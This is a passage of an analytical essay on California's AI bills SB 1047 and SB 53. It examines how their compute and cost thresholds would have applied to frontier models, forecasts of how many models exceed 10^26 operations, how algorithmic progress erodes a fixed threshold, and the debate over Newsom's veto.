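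The lack of a framework is also weak evidence of whether a developer would have been covered. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, that had committed internationally to publish one but had not done so by late 2025. This is consistent with their smaller training runs, but they may also just have been late.

Even a complete list of frontier developers under SB 53 would not match the list under SB 1047. SB 53 has no cost trigger, so it includes cheap training runs just above 10^26 operations that SB 1047 would have exempted. It also explicitly counts later training toward the total. In addition, a company might have published its framework because of a model still in training.

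Under SB 53's revenue test, a young company with a very large model but little revenue doesn't have to publish a framework, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to have a safety protocol.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the law "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 does require less of companies, but it probably applies to slightly more models than SB 1047 would have.

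### Outside counts under SB 53

Published estimates of how many companies fall under SB 53 differ. CSIS counts two, xAI and OpenAI, because Epoch AI's database listed only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10^26 operations in May 2026. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* also gives a total of three models.

These counts include only models with a published estimate of training compute. CSIS found about fifteen more models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* had already identified 33 above 10^25 a year earlier. Models without a specific estimate probably explain much of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also lack one, so the total of two companies is probably too low.

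Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives a higher figure of five to eight companies, including Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model meets the threshold and that existing training runs are several orders of magnitude below it. Both statements can be right only if all of those companies were already training much larger models. The statement about current models is wrong in any case, since Grok 3 passed the threshold in February 2025.

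SB 1047 would have covered fewer models than the EU's AI Act, mainly because its compute threshold was ten times higher. CSIS attributes the difference to the bill's cost test, but that test would not have exempted any of the three models CSIS counts.

### Two forecasts of how many models would pass 10^26

In spring 2025, two groups of researchers forecast how many models would exceed 10^26 operations. Both used Epoch AI's database of "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or among the best of their time. Neither group applied a cost threshold or forecast the number of developers.

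Epoch AI first projected the compute of the largest training run from how much a developer would invest in hardware, how much performance that money would buy, and how long the run would last. It then projected the number of notable models each year and used past data to estimate the distribution of their compute relative to the largest run. Finally, it drew random samples from this distribution to estimate how many models would exceed each threshold.

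In the median scenario, the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the hardware for that run costs $200 billion by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest model's compute. The aggressive scenario has a $1 trillion cluster and more than 50 such models a year.

Kumar and Manning started with the total compute used for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models in each tenfold size range used roughly ten times as much compute in total as those in the range below. In most of their simulations, the largest model took between 5% and 50%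 of each year's total. A model that takes half the total leaves room for at most one other of the same size, while one that takes 5% leaves room for up to 19 others.

The table gives the cumulative number of models above 10^26 operations in each forecast. Epoch AI's dates refer to the start of a year, so the table lists them under the end of the previous year.

| End of year | Epoch AI: median | Epoch AI: conservative to aggressive | Kumar and Manning: median | Kumar and Manning: 90% interval |
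|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 10 | – | 7 | 3–11 |
| 2026 | About 30 | About 10–80 | 24 | 12–38 |
| 2027 | About 80 | – | 47 | 27–81 |
| 2028 | – | – | 81 | 45–148 |
| 2029 | 235 | 61–528 | – | – |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the number of models above lower thresholds from 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within their 90% intervals. This is a fairly weak test because they built the method with data from the same years.

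### How the forecasts compare with the models so far

The central count of four models at the end of 2025 is below both medians but inside Kumar and Manning's interval. Counting only the three models with published estimates gives a number at the very bottom of that interval. If all 13 models in the high column had crossed the threshold, both medians would have been too low.

The forecasts also count models differently from the bill. If xAI reused Grok 3's base model for Grok 4, Epoch AI's method would count the two as one model, but SB 1047 could have treated them as separate covered models.

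The forecasts for the end of 2026 are harder to check. CSIS still found only three models in May 2026, far below the median forecasts of 24 and 30. Some of the difference must be because developers have released many models without saying how much compute they used.

There was also a real pause in very large training runs. Besides the shift to reinforcement learning, Transformer cites a shortage of chips, which kept companies from making pre-training runs much larger while also serving customers and running experiments. In its median scenario, Epoch AI assumed the largest runs would keep growing at their earlier rate.

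The history of the 10^25 threshold suggests that the number of models above a threshold can rise quickly after a slow start. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25, in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). Kumar and Manning put the total at four at the end of 2023 and 24 a year later. The central count for 10^26 was also four ten months after Grok 3's release. If the second year is similar, that count would reach about 24 at the end of 2026, the same as Kumar and Manning's median. But the pause in larger runs makes this comparison less reliable, and too few developers publish their compute to test it.

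### What the cost trigger would have done to the forecasts

The $100 million cost trigger would have mattered more as training runs above 10^26 operations became common. Kumar and Manning's median projections for the end of 2028 are 81 models above 10^26 operations and 27 above 10^27. Those above 10^27 would almost certainly have passed the cost trigger. On B200 chips in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 10^27 operations cost more than $100 million at any price above $0.65 per chip-hour, and the lowest B200 price in early 2026 was $2.31.

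The other 54 or so would be between the two levels. A run on B200s at $2.31 an hour, using 8-bit arithmetic, costs $100 million at about 2.8×10^26 operations. In Kumar and Manning's method, models are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 24 of these 54 models (45%) would be below that point. If all of them used computing this cheap, the bill would have covered about 57 models instead of 81. At the much higher B200 prices of late 2026, the bill would have exempted few or none of them.

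The state could also have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027. Kumar and Manning suggest a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Their median estimate is that 14 to 16 models a year would be covered from 2025 to 2028 if the threshold included every new model within a factor of ten of the largest. California's Government Operations Agency could have kept the number of covered models fairly stable by raising the threshold each year, but the bill required it to consider the models' risks as well as their size.

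## How algorithmic progress would have changed what the bill covered

SB 1047 counted the operations used to train a model, but the harms it aimed to prevent depend on what the model can do. Algorithmic progress, which includes better designs, data and training methods, lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Over time, it would have let increasingly capable models stay below 10^26 operations, and one early draft of the bill had a provision to address this.

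### What a yearly improvement does to a fixed threshold

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today will then take the following amount after t years:

compute needed = 10^26 ÷ g^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), matching a model trained with 10^26 operations today would take 3.3×10^25 operations after one year and 1.1×10^25 after two. The bill would still exempt a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations two years from now, even though it would perform like one trained with 9×10^26 today.

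Cheaper hardware also lowers the cost of reaching a given capability. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. If cloud prices had fallen at the same rate, better hardware and algorithms together would have cut the cost of matching a $140 million training run to about $31 million after one year and $7 million after two. Better algorithms alone would have cut it to $47 million after one year. In practice, the hardware gains came in bursts, and the rise in rental prices in 2026 cancelled some of them.

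Better algorithms can reduce a model's training compute below the compute threshold in the bill's definition, and cheaper hardware can reduce its training cost below the cost threshold.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

The most cited estimate comes from Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 231 language models. It estimates that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3), usually rounded to 3.

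Later estimates vary enormously. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that reviews them, describes two main methods. The first picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draws a line through those models over time. The slope gives the yearly rate. The second fits a statistical model to compute, capability and release date together. Both methods are limited because few models have known training compute, and the second also rests on doubtful assumptions. The 2024 study, for instance, assumed that all developers had equally good techniques at any given time. The essay cites a critique by Parker Whitfill, who argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

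The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. The paper used the first method on models from 2023 to 2025 to measure "catch-up", the speed at which later models reach an existing capability with less compute. The median across capability levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was almost 60×. Catch-up is the rate that matters most for SB 1047 because it affects how soon an exempt model can match a covered one.

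But the results for individual capability levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000. A commenter on the full study thought this spread showed that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had caused the high result. Without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The commenter withdrew the objection about those two models but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks.

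Other researchers get lower numbers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments to reconstruct the gains of 2012 to 2023 and gets a factor of 2.1 a year. Gundlach's later article, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at a factor of about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, leaves out distilled models, and has a main result of a factor of 6, according to Epoch AI's review.

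The table applies these rates to a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start.

| Source | Yearly factor | What it covers | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Same data and model size | 6.3×10^25 | 3.9×10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.8×10^25 | 2.3×10^25 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 2.8 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3.5×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |
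| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | Mostly pre-training | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 |
| Epoch AI, newsletter's best guess | 10 | All training | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 6.3×10^24 | 3.9×10^23 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^22 |

The last figure is hard to believe because it is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A rate that high may hold for a few months of catching up, but it can't be extrapolated over years.

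Several estimates of algorithmic progress are close to 3, but they don't measure the same thing, so their similarity doesn't necessarily confirm any of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, sets the 2024 study beside a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a factor of 3 from *The Price of Progress* (2025). *The Price of Progress* starts from the falling price of running a model, which can drop without training becoming cheaper. It then limits the data to open models to remove the effect of competition, and divides out the effect of cheaper hardware.

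For SB 1047, a factor of 3 is a reasonable low estimate because it mostly leaves out post-training, the source of much recent improvement. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Epoch AI acknowledges that this guess might change from one day to the next.

### Whether past rates apply to models near 10^26

Gundlach and colleagues also question whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. They trained small models of two designs, the transformer and the older LSTM, which was the standard for language before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance level and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

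They then extended these curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain since 2012, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data. At a small scale of 10^16 operations, the total gain was only about 20-fold.

This matters for a threshold fixed in 2024, because the leading developers had already made both changes by then. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, and not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A fast historical rate therefore does not guarantee that models trained with less compute would soon have matched a 10^26-operation model from 2024.

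Their evidence is limited at the scale the bill covered, though. The largest experiments used around 10^18 operations, a hundred million times fewer than the compute threshold. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and relies on other researchers' estimates for the effect of better data. In its review, Epoch AI suspects that data explains much of the recent progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain that gain, but developers have gone from training on raw web pages to using carefully filtered and synthetic text aimed at particular skills.

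AI systems that do AI research could raise the rate further. The review considers whether they would set off a feedback loop in which better models find better training methods, which then produce still better models. Correcting the assumed rate from 3 to 10 makes such a loop look more likely. But if most gains appear only in large training runs, researchers can't get them without more compute. The author thinks this need for compute would probably hold progress back, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a single year, which would leave a threshold set at any fixed number of operations with little meaning.

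### Three cases from 2025

GPT-5 is the clearest sign that algorithmic progress could have taken capable models outside SB 1047's coverage. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training lets a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training that includes reasoning methods performs as well as a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training without them. SB 1047 would have covered the more expensive model if it used more than 10^26 operations, but the other model would have cost far too little to be covered.

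The tenfold figure is rough, rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. It also leaves out the extra computing that reasoning models do when they answer questions. The bill did not count that computing either, so a developer could have shifted computing from training to answering and built an equally capable model that the bill did not cover.

OpenAI seems to have done something like this with GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks such as coding and search. The bill would very probably have covered GPT-4.5, but probably not GPT-5. GPT-5's case is less certain because it used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, according to a note in Epoch AI's review. If Grok 4 used 5×10^26 operations, that would put GPT-5 at about 10^26, the bill's threshold.

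DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4% of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it came close to OpenAI's o1 in performance within months. Epoch AI thinks rapid algorithmic progress makes this less surprising, especially if DeepSeek trained its model on the outputs of stronger ones. But o1 was probably below the threshold too, so this case shows how fast a competitor can catch up, not that an exempt model matched a covered one.

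In MIRI's data set, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, was trained with an estimated 3.8×10^24 operations and scored 65.9 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. Grok 3, released that February, scored between 45 and 50, judging by the levels at which it appears in the data. Even on the low estimate of 3×10^26 operations for Grok 3, the DeepSeek model used about 80 times less compute. Part of that gap reflects Grok 3's inefficiency and the DeepSeek model's reasoning training, and a higher benchmark average doesn't prove that a model can cause more harm. Still, a law that covered Grok 3 but not the higher-scoring DeepSeek model would have been hard to defend on grounds of capability.

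Distillation complicates these comparisons. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Savings like that are possible only because someone has already trained the larger model. According to Epoch AI's review, there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If so, o3 would be an exempt model distilled from a covered one.

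### Why the largest models would have stayed covered

Developers can use better algorithms to save money, or they can spend the same amount or more on a stronger model. According to Epoch AI's trend page, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. As long as that growth continues, the largest models will move further above a fixed threshold each year, however efficient training becomes.

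This growth also delays the moment when an exempt model can match a covered one. The delay is the time it takes for the compute needed to fall from the original model's total to 10^26:

| Compute of the covered model | Delay at a factor of 3 a year | Delay at a factor of 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6×10^26 (middle estimate for GPT-4.5) | 10 months | 5 months |
| 5×10^26 (Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4) | 18 months | 8 months |
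| 5×10^27 | 43 months | 20 months |

GPT-5 came out between five and six months after GPT-4.5, which fits the faster rate, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish it. Larger training runs would have made the bill more effective, as the last row shows. If dangerous capabilities first appeared in a model trained with 5×10^27 operations, its developer would have had to assess them at least a year and a half before anyone could reproduce them below the threshold.

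That advantage depends on the most capable models also being the largest, which was not always true in 2025. Some very large models, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat their smaller rivals. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because developers could not keep expanding reasoning training so quickly for much more than a year. By then, it would make up most of the compute in a training run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

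### The performance test that legislators removed

The bill's first drafts were written to account for algorithmic progress directly. They covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Performance would have been measured with common benchmarks of general performance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in April 2024 that the aim was to keep covering models powerful enough to cause critical harms as training became more efficient.

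In effect, this would have lowered the compute threshold automatically. If algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 3 a year, a model would have needed only about a third of 10^26 operations to be covered in 2025 and a ninth in 2026. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay by a supporter, also read the clause as excluding a model only if it used fewer than 10^26 operations and was not expected to match the 2024 standard.

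Industry groups said nobody could tell which models the clause covered. A coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association, called the category unclear. Another coalition, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, complained of "little to no certainty" about what it meant in practice. The Senate committee partly agreed and asked who would decide which benchmarks were common. No public model had used 10^26 operations in 2024, so a developer would also have had to estimate how such a model would perform, by extrapolating the performance curves of smaller models, and compare its own model with that estimate.

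Opponents also worried that the clause would eventually cover small models with similar general ability, even ones that did worse on every benchmark, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. State senator Scott Wiener made a concession in June 2024. At a town hall covered in Transformer's *Wiener*, he announced that a model would also have to cost at least $100 million to be covered, and said, "We're not looking to cover startups." The amended bill also dropped the performance test.

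In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to the two investment firms, Wiener (2024) presented the $100 million condition as a protection for start-ups. He defended the threshold of 10^26 operations as a way to exclude models that developers had already tested and found unable to cause critical harm.

Some supporters were dismayed. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi wrote, "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." He pointed out that exempt models would grow stronger as compute became cheaper and algorithms improved. He still hoped the practical effect would be small, because the largest companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model.

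The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), by contrast, argued in its reply to Wiener that the definition would cover more and more models, including those of start-ups. It compared the definition to the export controls of the 1990s, whose limits for supercomputers would apply to today's smartphones. That comparison suits a rule based only on computing power, but SB 1047 also had a cost trigger. If prices had fallen enough for a start-up to afford 10^26 operations, the cost trigger would have exempted it. The firm also cited three existing models above 3×10^25 operations as a sign of the bill's reach, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

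The two predictions are partly compatible, because the number of covered models could have risen as large companies spent more while the most capable exempt model improved every year.

### What the performance test would have caught in 2025

The effect on the bill's coverage depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table lists the 2025 models whose estimated compute would have been above the threshold if it were lowered to account for one year of progress after 2024. It omits models that were already above 10^26 or might have been.

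| Yearly factor | Threshold in 2025 | Additional models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 4.8×10^25 | Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Behemoth |
| 3 | 3.3×10^25 | Also Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 10 | 10^25 | Also GPT-4.1, o3, Qwen3-Max, Pangu Ultra |
| 30 | 3.3×10^24 | Also DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Llama 4 Scout |

Some of these are close calls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, is barely above the threshold in its row, and it came out in February, before a full year of progress. At a factor of 10, the test would have covered at least seven developers (xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei), compared with three or four under the final bill.

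A single line is also cruder than the clause, which depended on the performance that a particular model's compute could be expected to produce. An efficient developer would have reached the 2024 standard with less compute than an inefficient one. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 with more than 10^26 operations during 2024, so by 2025 there was a real model to compare with. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it fell short of "similar or greater performance". DeepSeek could have faced the same problem with V3.2-Exp.

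DeepSeek-V3 also shows why the clause alarmed start-ups. Its computing cost about $5.6 million, so the test could have covered developers with less than a tenth of the budget that Wiener later set as the minimum.

Under that draft, however, developers of covered models had fewer duties if they qualified for a "limited duty exemption" by showing that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, for instance because it was no more capable than models already known to be safe. Many of the models in the table would probably have qualified. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June 2024, shortly after the performance test was dropped. Restoring the test without the exemption would therefore have put the full set of duties on many more companies.

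### Newsom's objection and the replies

In his veto message, Newsom warned about smaller, specialised models and wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that any framework had to "keep pace with the technology itself" and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

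Newsom's warning about smaller models combines two concerns. One is that general-purpose models will need less and less compute to reach a given level of performance. Evidence from 2025 supports him on this, since GPT-5 probably fell outside the definition that covered the weaker GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also finds that the performance of leading models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

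The other concern is narrow models, such as one trained only on biological data. Algorithmic progress in language models is weak evidence about these. The deleted performance test would not have helped either, because it measured general performance, and a specialised model could do badly on general benchmarks but still be dangerous in its own field.

Supporters replied that the veto left the large models unregulated too. Wiener said that companies building a very powerful technology now "face no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi attacked Newsom's preference for regulating how people use AI. He argued that once a developer builds a dangerous system, the state cannot enforce limits on what users do with it, so safety rules have to apply during development.

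Wiener had also explained why the bill started with size, in a statement quoted by the Senate committee. He said that average performance rises predictably with training compute, and that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models without testing them. On this view, 10^26 operations marked the limit of experience with existing models, not a guarantee that every model below it was safe.

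In 2024, falling below the threshold was evidence that a model was safe, because developers had already tested every such model or a close relative of it. That evidence became weaker each year. By late 2025, a new model trained with 5×10^25 operations could do things that no 2024 model could, so being below the threshold was no longer evidence that it was safe. Newsom's argument was a better case for amending the definition than for having no law, unless the false sense of security would have done more harm than the safety duties would have done good, and he offered no evidence that it would.

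### What the state agency could have repaired

From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold as algorithms improved, for example to the 10^25 operations that the Assembly committee had mentioned. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^25 operations would match an earlier 10^26 model after about two years. If they became 10 times as efficient each year, this would take one year. In either case, this could have happened before the agency's first deadline.

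The cost trigger would have cancelled most of the effect of lowering the compute trigger. If algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 3 a year, the agency would have had to cut the compute trigger to about 6×10^24 operations by January 2027 to keep covering the equivalent of a 10^26 model from mid-2024. That much computing costs about $9 million on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. With 3% annual inflation, the cost trigger would have been about $106 million.

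At those prices, lowering the compute threshold below about 7.5×10^25 operations would have had no effect. At the B200 prices of November 2026, that floor would have been about 4×10^25. The agency could therefore have offset only three to nine months of algorithmic progress if efficiency tripled each year, and less if it rose faster. The agency could not have offset any progress for models trained in 8-bit arithmetic on H100s at $2 an hour.

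The agency would have had more room to lower the compute threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million, which buys about a quarter of the 3×10^25 operations required, so the agency could have cut the compute threshold by about three-quarters before the cost condition became the stricter of the two. But this would have affected only modified versions of models that were already covered.

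The agency also could not easily have brought back the performance test, because it had the power to update only the numbers of operations, not to write a rule based on benchmark results. Andreessen Horowitz complained that this power had no guardrails and might one day be used against start-ups, but the cost trigger was a strong guardrail against that.

In SB 53, the legislature used a revenue threshold to protect small companies instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a threshold of $100 million for "large developers" in 2025, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A large company still meets a revenue threshold when its training runs become cheaper, so the state could lower the compute threshold to cover more of that company's models, even if they cost little to train. However, SB 53 still doesn't cover models trained with fewer than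 10^26 operations, no matter how capable they are.
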